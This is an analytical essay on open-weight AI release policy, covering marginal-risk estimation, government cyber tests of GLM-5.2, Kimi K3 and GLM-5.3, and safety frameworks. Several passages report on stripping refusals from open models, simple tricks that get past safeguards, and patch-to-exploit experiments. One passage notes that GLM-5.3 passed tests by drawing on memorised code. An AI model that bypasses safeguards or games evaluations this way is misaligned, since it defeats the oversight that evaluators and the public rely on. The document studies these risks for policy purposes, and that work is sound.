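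They reason that a model is only one of the things a competitor needs. Publishing its weights doesn't give anyone the data, staff and computing power to train the next one, or the data centres to serve millions of users. A start-up that builds on free weights may still rent its computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, all of which signed the July letter, so the largest companies can profit whichever model it chooses.

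The growth in hosting companies from 27 to 90 is evidence against the broadest version of this critique, because open weights allowed many new firms to sell access to good models. But those firms still need chips, and Nvidia dominates the chip market, so open weights can reduce the power of model developers without affecting that of chipmakers and cloud companies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier studies of open models, finding that computing power, data and expertise create hierarchies among users of these models too.

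Open weights can also shift power from one group of companies to another. In Dunivin's sample of 2026 papers that used a single family of models, Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use, and Qwen alone for about half. A researcher who switches from OpenAI's models to Qwen can keep the current version forever, but depends on Alibaba to release the next one.

There are two main answers to the critique. *Open AI in the Wild* argues that people gain something valuable even if the industry stays concentrated, because they control the model they run and the data they give it. That seems right, since a hospital that keeps its records private benefits no matter who made its chips. But the benefit goes to individual users and doesn't give the public any say in what companies build next.

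The other answer is to share more than the weights. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats open weights as a first requirement and argues that communities would also need to govern data and computing power together. Its example is BLOOM, a language model whose makers trained it on shared public computing and then published the weights. Sharing only one layer is fragile, because if the public pays for the computers and a company keeps the resulting model, the public has no control over what it helped create. Someone also has to maintain the software that runs models on personal computers. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) examines who maintains one such program, llama.cpp, and who captures the value.

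In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which began a practical test of the critique. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had co-written the July letter. Huang (2026) said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models. The deal would make the leading seller of AI chips the owner of the main place where people find open models, which is close to what Widder, Whittaker and West had warned about.

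Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder, and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Outsiders can check part of this by testing whether it remains as easy to find and run models on AMD's chips as on Nvidia's. If Nvidia broke the promise, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, and developers could publish new ones elsewhere, though they would find it harder to replace Hugging Face's audience of 18 million.

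## How much harm does releasing weights add?

Supporters and critics of open weights mostly agree that criminals can use a published model. They disagree about how much this adds to what criminals could already do with search engines, older software and other companies' models.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure for estimating this addition, based on the way computer security specialists analyse threats. An analyst applies it to one kind of misuse at a time, because the same model may add a lot to one and nothing to another. For cyberattacks, Kapoor and colleagues worked through the example of using AI to find software flaws automatically:

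1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. The attackers here could be lone hackers, small groups or states. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, adds that organised cybercrime relies on a network of specialists, such as brokers who sell access to hacked systems. He thinks privately run AI agents could transform this network by helping with many of its tasks at once.
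2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They also need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, run the same flaw-finding tools themselves, and pay outsiders who report problems.
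4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to find flaws automatically.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems than an intruder does.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not drastically shift the balance between attack and defence.

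Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk of this kind at the time. They also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those studies could still be right, but they did not by themselves show that open models had increased the danger.

The framework was not meant to settle whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of a release and the downsides of withholding one, and it can't cover risks that nobody has thought of. Its conclusion about cyberattacks was explicitly about early 2024. The findings at the fourth and sixth steps are most likely to change as models improve, so the 2026 evidence matters most there.

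### Small additions and a moving baseline

The fourth step requires a baseline, and developers can choose one that makes their model look safer. OpenAI had to choose a baseline for gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025 as its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, it assessed how well the model would resist tampering and what the model could do in dangerous fields.

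One biology test covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, practical know-how that written instructions tend to leave out. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b while acknowledging that doing so could add new biological capabilities.

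On this test, gpt-oss added little to existing open models. Compared with having no open models, though, its release gave anyone with suitable hardware a model that scored close to an expert. A high score on written questions doesn't mean that a user could do the laboratory work.

One objection to the first comparison is that every developer can make it. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each raises attackers' success rate by two percentage points over the best open model so far. Each company can truthfully say that it added only two points, but together they have added 20. Or suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day. Neither model adds any harm if the other is available, so on this measure neither company is responsible for the harm.

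Despite the objection, the first comparison is still useful for judging one company's decision. If an equally capable model really is available, withholding a second one protects nobody, and the developer would be right to say so. The comparison becomes misleading when people use it to judge a policy of letting every company publish.

A developer could report two figures for how much its model adds to attackers' abilities. The first would compare the model with the best substitute available now, to show whether withholding it would help. The second would compare it with the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 1, 2026, to show how far all the releases since then have raised those abilities. The developer should not count its own earlier models as substitutes, or it could make each release look harmless by publishing the previous one. A government worried about the cumulative increase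 could set a limit on the second figure.

Other developers would have to use the same date and tests. The date would also need to be updated occasionally, or the second figure would eventually overstate what open models add by including abilities that attackers could get from closed ones.

### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported tests of a model that Z.ai released as open weights in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it rented. One of its main cyber tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

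For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The 16 possible milestones range from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of milestones reached across all the flaws. The test therefore measures how well a model exploits a flaw that someone else has already found.

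CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They used ExploitBench and the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI had given GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
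| ExploitBench score | 21.4% (CAISI), 24% (joint test) | 32% | 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5, 57.2% for Mythos Preview |
| Flaws where the model could run any code it chose | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best public models |

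The two scores for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark suggest that a difference of two or three points means little, but the gap between K3 and the best closed models is far larger. K3's one complete network attack shows that, once somebody has given it initial access, it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without human help. But the simulated network had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a route through the network.

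These scores understate what open weights add for a criminal. To measure the closed models' full ability, the testers turned off their surrounding safeguards, and ordinary customers can't do that. To use Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2%, a criminal in July would have had to get into a vetted programme or steal a member's access. Anyone with enough computing power could run GLM-5.2, which scored 21.4%.

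Neither open model's built-in safeguards did much to prevent this. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 clearly malicious requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where the requests showed no bad intent. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did. CAISI regards its results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals.

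### GLM-5.3 and the narrowing gap

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, after a two-week delay for safety work. In September, Anthropic researchers who had tested the model reported that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the simulated test, but did not work against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could use the same abilities.

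*GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference that could be due to chance. In Z.ai's own tests of this task, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview gained the ability to run arbitrary code on 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, counting its best result under two sets of instructions. At the time, no other model had done so even once without special software around it.

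Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells competing models and has argued for keeping such abilities restricted, but other testers broadly agree with them. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI's assessment, published on September 17, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's ability to write attack code to be more than double its predecessor's.

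Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic attack scenarios, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three of the 13 at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

Irregular also found a reason why high scores on tests with planted flaws may overstate how well a model finds new flaws. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the program's code. A model that remembers the original version can spot a line that somebody has changed. Memory helps much less with a real flaw that has always been in the program, because the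 remembered version contains it too. Irregular had also seen closed models draw on memory in this way.

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI came closer to a real attack. Mozilla publishes repairs to Firefox's code before users receive the update containing them, a delay known as the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used published repairs to identify the flaws they fixed, then built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. A user could have had files and saved passwords stolen just by opening a malicious web page. The experiment used about $1,000 of computing.

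That price matters because the hardware needed to run GLM-5.3 is expensive to buy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of K3's but still far too large for an ordinary computer. But an attacker can rent the hardware for only as long as the job takes. Some attackers may not need to run the model themselves. Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand, linked to two companies that sell access to open models with the refusals removed. So the price of the machines probably keeps out fewer opportunistic attackers than it first appears to.

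By autumn 2026, attackers could download a model that exploited known flaws about as well as the one Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous to sell. The 2024 conclusion that open models add little to the risk of cyberattacks was therefore out of date, at least with respect to capability.

### From test results to real attacks

A capable model adds harm only if somebody uses it to attack people who would otherwise have been safe. Lambert argued in early October that this had hardly happened. He accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level at which Anthropic raised the alarm, but saw little public evidence that much had changed in the month since its release. He also claimed that if Mythos Preview's weights had got out in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased as existing trends sped up, but without a sudden jump in danger. He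 argued that critics of open weights had in effect predicted severe harm and were likely to turn out wrong.

Blanco dates that post to October 6 and reports that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by then. This is real evidence, but 39 days is a short time. If the release caused an average of one serious, publicly attributed attack a month, at random times, the chance of seeing none in 39 days would be e^(−1.3), or about 27%. At three a month, it would be about 2%. The quiet period therefore makes frequent attacks of this kind unlikely, but it is consistent with occasional ones. Attackers also need time to start using a new model, and investigators need time to work out what happened.

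Attribution is an even bigger problem. Anthropic was able to document criminals and spies using AI agents to break into networks because they were using models it hosted. When somebody runs an open model on their own machines, no provider has a log of it. The public record will therefore contain more misuse of closed models than of open ones, even if attackers use both equally.

Later in October, companies and researchers disclosed a wave of severe vulnerabilities, which people began to call "Black October". The vulnerabilities included flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code. Then the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. On October 30, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

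He still largely agreed with what he had written, but he was "nervous about it" and stressed that he is not a security expert. He thought "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for the expensive and turbulent period he now expected, in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability without calling it a disaster. He also noted that an attack usually takes several steps. Someone using Epoch AI's Firefox attack, for example, would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

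The October events don't settle the argument for either side. A newly disclosed flaw is not an attack, and disclosing a flaw is often the first step towards fixing it. Lambert saw reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, and said that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed. The table separates what people have linked to open models from what they have not.

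| Event | What happened | Link to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns documented by Anthropic | Criminals and spies used AI agents to break into networks | None, since they used Anthropic's closed models |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI's models attacked the platform during a test | None in the attack; the victim used GLM-5.2 to investigate |
| PHP and GitLab flaws, October 2026 | People disclosed severe vulnerabilities | Not established |
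| Suspected theft at Binance, October 2026 | The company paused withdrawals | Not established |
| Firefox attacks, October 2026 | Researchers built working attacks | GLM-5.3, in an experiment without victims |

There is strong evidence that open models could help attackers, but much weaker evidence about how much they have helped. To learn more, investigators would need to recover attackers' computers or get records from companies that rent out hardware. Even then, they would have to work out whether the same attackers would have succeeded with another model.

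### Sexual images made without consent

Open image models have a longer record of harm, and the victims are easier to identify. People have used them to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues also applied their six steps to this problem and concluded that open models had already added considerable risk by early 2024.

People were making such images with Photoshop long before these models existed, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models made the images easier to produce and easier to tailor to a particular person. A user could fine-tune a model on photographs of that person, and once somebody had shared the altered model, people with no technical skill could use it. Many image models also run on a laptop or a phone, so users don't need expensive hardware.

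The developer of a closed image model can enforce limits on what it produces, although they may fail. Users of an open model can easily get around such limits. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to several incidents in which open models had caused clear harm, including emotional distress. Victims of altered images also face extortion. This evidence is stronger than any for cyberattacks with open models, because it concerns harm people have already suffered and shows what open models added to older tools.

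Defenders can also do less. A software company can repair a flaw that an attacker has used, but the victim of a sexual image can't make everyone who has seen it forget it. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to stop the general models from spreading, and recommended acting against models adapted specifically to make such images and against the distribution of the images. StopNCII, a non-profit, for example, coordinates the removal of known images across online platforms, but it can't remove them from private messages or from sites that refuse to cooperate.

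The same six steps therefore led to a finding of low marginal risk for one kind of misuse and considerable marginal risk for another. Amodei's worry about biology would need its own analysis.

### Protections that survive release

A little further training can undo a model's refusals, so leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model is a more durable approach. An attacker then has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

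Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on October 23, 2026. Brand said in the podcast that Moonshot would keep the model to itself for about two weeks before releasing the weights, which it promised by November 4. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

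Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its 57.5-percentage-point improvement over the previous model, K3. It was still far better at hacking than K3, probably because attacking software depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

Filtering might work better in fields where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from other knowledge, as some of it may be in biology. It could also make models less useful to defenders, because a model trained on less material about attacks may be worse at recognising them. The drop from 90.5% to 81% doesn't show how durable the protection is. To find out, Moonshot or an outside tester would have to train the published model on attack material and measure how much time and money it took to recover the lost ability.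 If recovery took an afternoon, the filtering would stop only the least determined attackers.

Other protections still work after the weights are released because they don't depend on the model. Companies that host open models know which ones their customers are using, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these companies to monitor for misuse. This monitoring would not cover people who run a model themselves or use hosts that advertise models without refusals, but it could cover many users who lack the hardware to run one.

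The most reliable measures make an attack fail whichever model the attacker has. For example, Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. That would protect Firefox users from attackers using GLM-5.3 or closed models, and from skilled attackers working without AI. It would also keep working when somebody releases a better model.

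## Can a company judge the public interest in its own release?

Moonshot decided for itself how much hacking ability to remove from Kimi K3.1 Pro and when to publish the weights. Most developers make such decisions alone. They know their models better than any outsider, but they also gain or lose money from these decisions.

### Why companies can restrict too much or release too much

Commey uses a short formula to describe how a developer would rank its options if it considered only its own interests:

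U = π − χJ

- U is what a release option is worth to the developer.
- π (pi) is the developer's profit from that option.
- J is the total harm the option causes, with later harm counting for less.
- χ (chi) is the share of that harm the developer bears itself, for example through lawsuits.

The table applies the formula to two invented companies that each bear a tenth of the harm (χ = 0.1). The benefit column shows the benefit to everyone, including the developer.

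| Company and option | Profit | Benefit to everyone | Harm | Net for the developer | Net for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription company, hosted service | 100 | 150 | 10 | 99 | 140 |
| Subscription company, open weights | 20 | 220 | 60 | 14 | 160 |
| Platform company, hosted service | 40 | 150 | 10 | 39 | 140 |
| Platform company, open weights | 90 | 220 | 120 | 78 | 100 |

The subscription company keeps its model closed, although publishing it would leave society 20 units better off. The platform company publishes a more dangerous model, which leaves society 40 units worse off.

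Stricter liability would correct only the platform company's decision. If it had to bear more than about 45% of the harm, it would keep its model closed. The subscription company would stay closed at any value of χ, because it ignores benefits to other people, and liability in the formula covers only harm.

Companies have incentives both to restrict their models and to release them openly. Commey points out that a closed developer keeps its subscription revenue, its users' data and their dependence on it, whether or not the restriction gives defenders any useful time. An open developer can gain by making its model the standard that others build on, or by giving away something close to what a rival sells. Cloud companies can profit either way, and chipmakers sell hardware to people who run models themselves.

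Some developers openly give commercial reasons for releasing their models. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). A profitable decision can also benefit the public, but a company's choice to make it is weak evidence that it does.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta has published and withheld its best models at different times, so we can compare its reasons for each choice. It launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023. Fortune (2026) says the models gave Meta influence over the wider industry, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

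In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a letter published alongside Llama 3.1 that open models would cost developers less, let them keep control of their data, and stop power from concentrating in a few companies. He also explained how openness served Meta. The company didn't make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving one away. It also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology the way its apps depended on Apple's phones.

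A year later he was more cautious. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

In April 2026, Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights. The model ran Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners could use it through an API. Fortune (2026) considered this more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open future versions. The Next Web (2026) explained the decision as a commercial one, since publishing the model would have given up the advantage of a secret design during a close race.

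Meta then changed course again. On August 10 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) described its licence as "permissive". On October 15, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. It can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers working together. The model's licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, though apparently not all, can use it for free.

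Zuckerberg explained the return to openness in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on August 10. His main argument is about the balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business. He concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

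This argument resembles the one he made in 2024, and it would have applied equally well in April 2026, when Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private. It therefore can't explain why Meta withheld the weights in April and published a version in October. The essay's only explanation of the timing is that Meta's new research division is now "up and running", which describes the company's readiness but gives no new evidence about benefits or risks. Meta may have needed the time for safety work, since the October model received additional safety training, but outsiders can't tell whether safety or competition determined the date.

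The essay also gives less information about how Meta makes money than the 2024 letter did. PPC Land found that the essay's 6,542 words never mention advertising, which provides nearly all of Meta's revenue. The omission doesn't make the argument wrong, but readers need that information to judge Meta's motives.

The essay's approach to biological risk is a larger problem. Zuckerberg notes that there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is, and says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That plan is sensible for a hosted service, but once weights are published, Meta could change only later models, and the first harmful example could be serious.

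### Do Anthropic's warnings protect its business?

Anthropic faces the opposite suspicion. It sells access to closed models, and free models of similar quality threaten its income, so it could benefit from persuading governments that open weights are dangerous. Uren cites an anonymous source, described by Axios as close to the Trump administration, who said that every three to five months leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for a ban on open-weight models. The source didn't name Anthropic.

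Dario Amodei answered the charge in July 2026, in the Anthropic statement that also responded to the industry's letter on open weights. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. He acknowledged that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He also argued that such a ban would do little for safety, because the people most likely to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

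Amodei also wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on large-scale distillation of American models, and require safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

Amodei answers the accusation about a ban but not the wider conflict of interest. The first two measures would slow some of Anthropic's strongest competitors. The third would apply to Anthropic too, which counts in the measure's favour, but the tests would probably be harder for open models to pass because anyone can remove their safeguards. Amodei may sincerely believe in all three measures, and each may be good policy, but we can't tell from his motives whether it is.

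We can check the factual part of Anthropic's warnings. Government testers in the United States and Japan also found that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable at cyber tasks, so we no longer have to take Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic's view that broad access will help attackers more than defenders in biology doesn't have comparable support yet. Zuckerberg's claim that everyone will be safer if everyone has the same tools needs the same scrutiny.

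### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) benefits all of humanity.

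The law doesn't say how much weight each interest should receive. A court will generally accept a decision made by informed directors with no personal stake in it, unless nobody of sound judgement would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed and that amount is smaller. A hospital attacked by someone using the company's model couldn't sue for a breach of this duty, though it might have other legal claims. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders.

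Anthropic created a trust that can choose a majority of its board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the foundation's safety committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. This power over releases is more direct than any the law itself gives.

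The effect of the legal status is hard to see. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because adequate safeguards didn't exist, and OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss with its test results. An ordinary company could have made the same decisions for the same reasons. Clearer evidence would be a published account of directors giving up a profitable release, or releasing a model at a loss, because of their duty to the public.

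### What company safety frameworks weigh

The leading developers have also written frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. These are more specific than a corporate charter, and typically set out which abilities count as dangerous, how the company will test for them, and which safeguards it will require if a model has them.

The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Meta first measures a model without its safeguards and assigns it one of three risk levels. Meta can deploy a "moderate or lower" model. A "high" model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, so Meta must reduce the risk to the moderate level before deploying it. A "critical" model poses a risk that Meta can't control in the planned deployment, or a danger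 during development.

Meta's staff record a model's intended uses and "anticipated benefits" at the start, but the three levels depend entirely on risk. The framework doesn't require an estimate of how large the benefits will be or who will receive them. This is reasonable for ruling out a catastrophe, which a company shouldn't be able to justify with benefits such as cheaper chatbots. But a model can meet these safety thresholds without anyone having shown that publishing its weights would serve the public better than offering it as a service.

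The frameworks also differ in how they treat rivals' releases. Meta includes only catastrophic outcomes that people couldn't already cause with existing tools without general-purpose AI, so a competitor can't change that baseline by publishing a dangerous model. However, part of Meta's definition of "critical" applies only if the model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so Meta's model could fall below that level if a similar one existed elsewhere. It could still count as "high" and need safeguards.

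OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change publicly and judged that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards in such a case, on the grounds that it would be adding little risk. Both clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, and share its weakness that small additions can add up. Each company would also decide for itself whether the conditions had been met, despite wanting to keep up with its rival.

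Outsiders can't always see how a company applied its own framework. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues criticised Meta for publishing Llama 4's weights without a public assessment against its framework. The 2026 version of the framework is better in this respect, because Meta promises to explain its tests and reasons in a report for each major release. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, it said the model had met the required thresholds and gave detailed results in an accompanying document. But the full evaluation report was to follow "soon", too late to influence the release.

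Under the April framework, either of two Meta executives could approve a model for deployment. In August, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent board of directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. He argued that nobody, including himself, should be the sole decision-maker, and encouraged other companies to do the same. The change lets more people object before a release. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can choose its directors, who also have a duty to the company. The October announcement doesn't mention the board's review.

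### Tying openness to test results

Other proposals would set the conditions for openness before a company has a particular model to release. In a paper written in July 2025 and posted to a research archive in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues propose publishing tiers in which a developer may open a model only as far as the developer has shown it to be safe. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the weights.

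*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives a good example of why shared tiers might help. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, trained it for malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Those models may have been just as safe, but the public had to trust the developers on that. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed also appeared after its release.

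The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues is more detailed. It sorts open-weight models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and later monitoring |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protective measures | Use a staged release, vetted access or a hosted service |
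| Red | The model crosses a limit set in advance for a severe danger | Suspend the release and reassess |

Developers would place a model by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could make it do, and how well society could cope. They would rightly judge the model that an attacker could produce through further training, rather than the version they ship. The same model could also move from yellow to green as defences improve.

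However, Tse and colleagues recommend combining these factors through "holistic judgment" and don't give a separate test for each. Two honest reviewers could therefore put the same model in different zones. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, which cites the company's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. That is a reason not to let the developer choose the zone alone, though it doesn't discredit the proposal.

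The framework's method for setting the level of testing is also a problem. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter testing for those well below. If closed models improve quickly, an open model that would have needed standard testing in April might need only light testing in December, although its abilities haven't changed. An attacker can't easily use a closed model instead while its safeguards hold, so progress in closed models doesn't make an open model safer. The framework's absolute limits and its advice to review cumulative risk would partly compensate for this, but it would be simpler to base the level of testing on what the model can do.

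Neither proposal's test includes the size of the benefits. Tse and colleagues list many benefits of open weights and tell developers to weigh them against the added risk, but their zones depend on risk alone. A company can use a tier to judge when a model is safe enough to publish. To claim that publication is in the public interest, the company would still have to show what people gain.

### Independent reviewers and public participation

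Tiers are more credible if someone other than the developer applies them. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set thresholds and document how to test for them. A developer could then submit a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, and reviewers could challenge it. Özcan and colleagues also suggest giving specialists a permanent role, like that of the scientific advisory board at the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban.

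Such reviewers would need full access to the model before its release, and their income shouldn't depend on the developer's approval. They should examine decisions to withhold a model as well as decisions to publish one, or they would correct only one of the two errors Commey analyses. They could still make mistakes. Cautious reviewers might delay useful models because people would blame them for an attack but rarely for a benefit that never arrived. Publishing their reasons would help others notice such mistakes.

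Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept in return for cheaper or more private AI. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger and colleagues distinguish four things people mean by democratising AI: letting more people use it, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and giving more people influence over how it is governed.

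Publishing weights can contribute to the first two, but it doesn't by itself share the developer's profits or give anyone a vote on the next release. When Zuckerberg writes that everyone should be able to direct superintelligence, he mostly means that people should control their own AI assistants. A person could have a free Meta assistant and still have no say in whether Meta publishes a model that helps criminals attack the local hospital.

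Surveys give some idea of what people want from governance. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. This is good evidence that many Americans don't want speed to come first. But the question was about rules in general, and someone could support them and still favour open weights. A more useful survey would describe a hosted service and a published model, explain the benefits and risks of each, and ask people to choose.

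Longer exercises let people learn about a subject before they answer. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model to follow the results. The exercise showed that public input can shape a model's behaviour. But Anthropic chose the question, which was about how a chatbot should behave rather than who should have the weights.

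A similar panel could consider release policy, perhaps by deciding how much additional risk of cyberattacks would be acceptable for a given improvement in access. It should do this before any company has a model ready to release, because a delay then costs money and creates pressure to approve the release. Technical reviewers could test each model against the panel's limits. Organisers would also need to include people from countries that don't develop advanced models, since anyone there could download the weights or become the victim of an attack.

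## How do governments justify allowing or restricting release?

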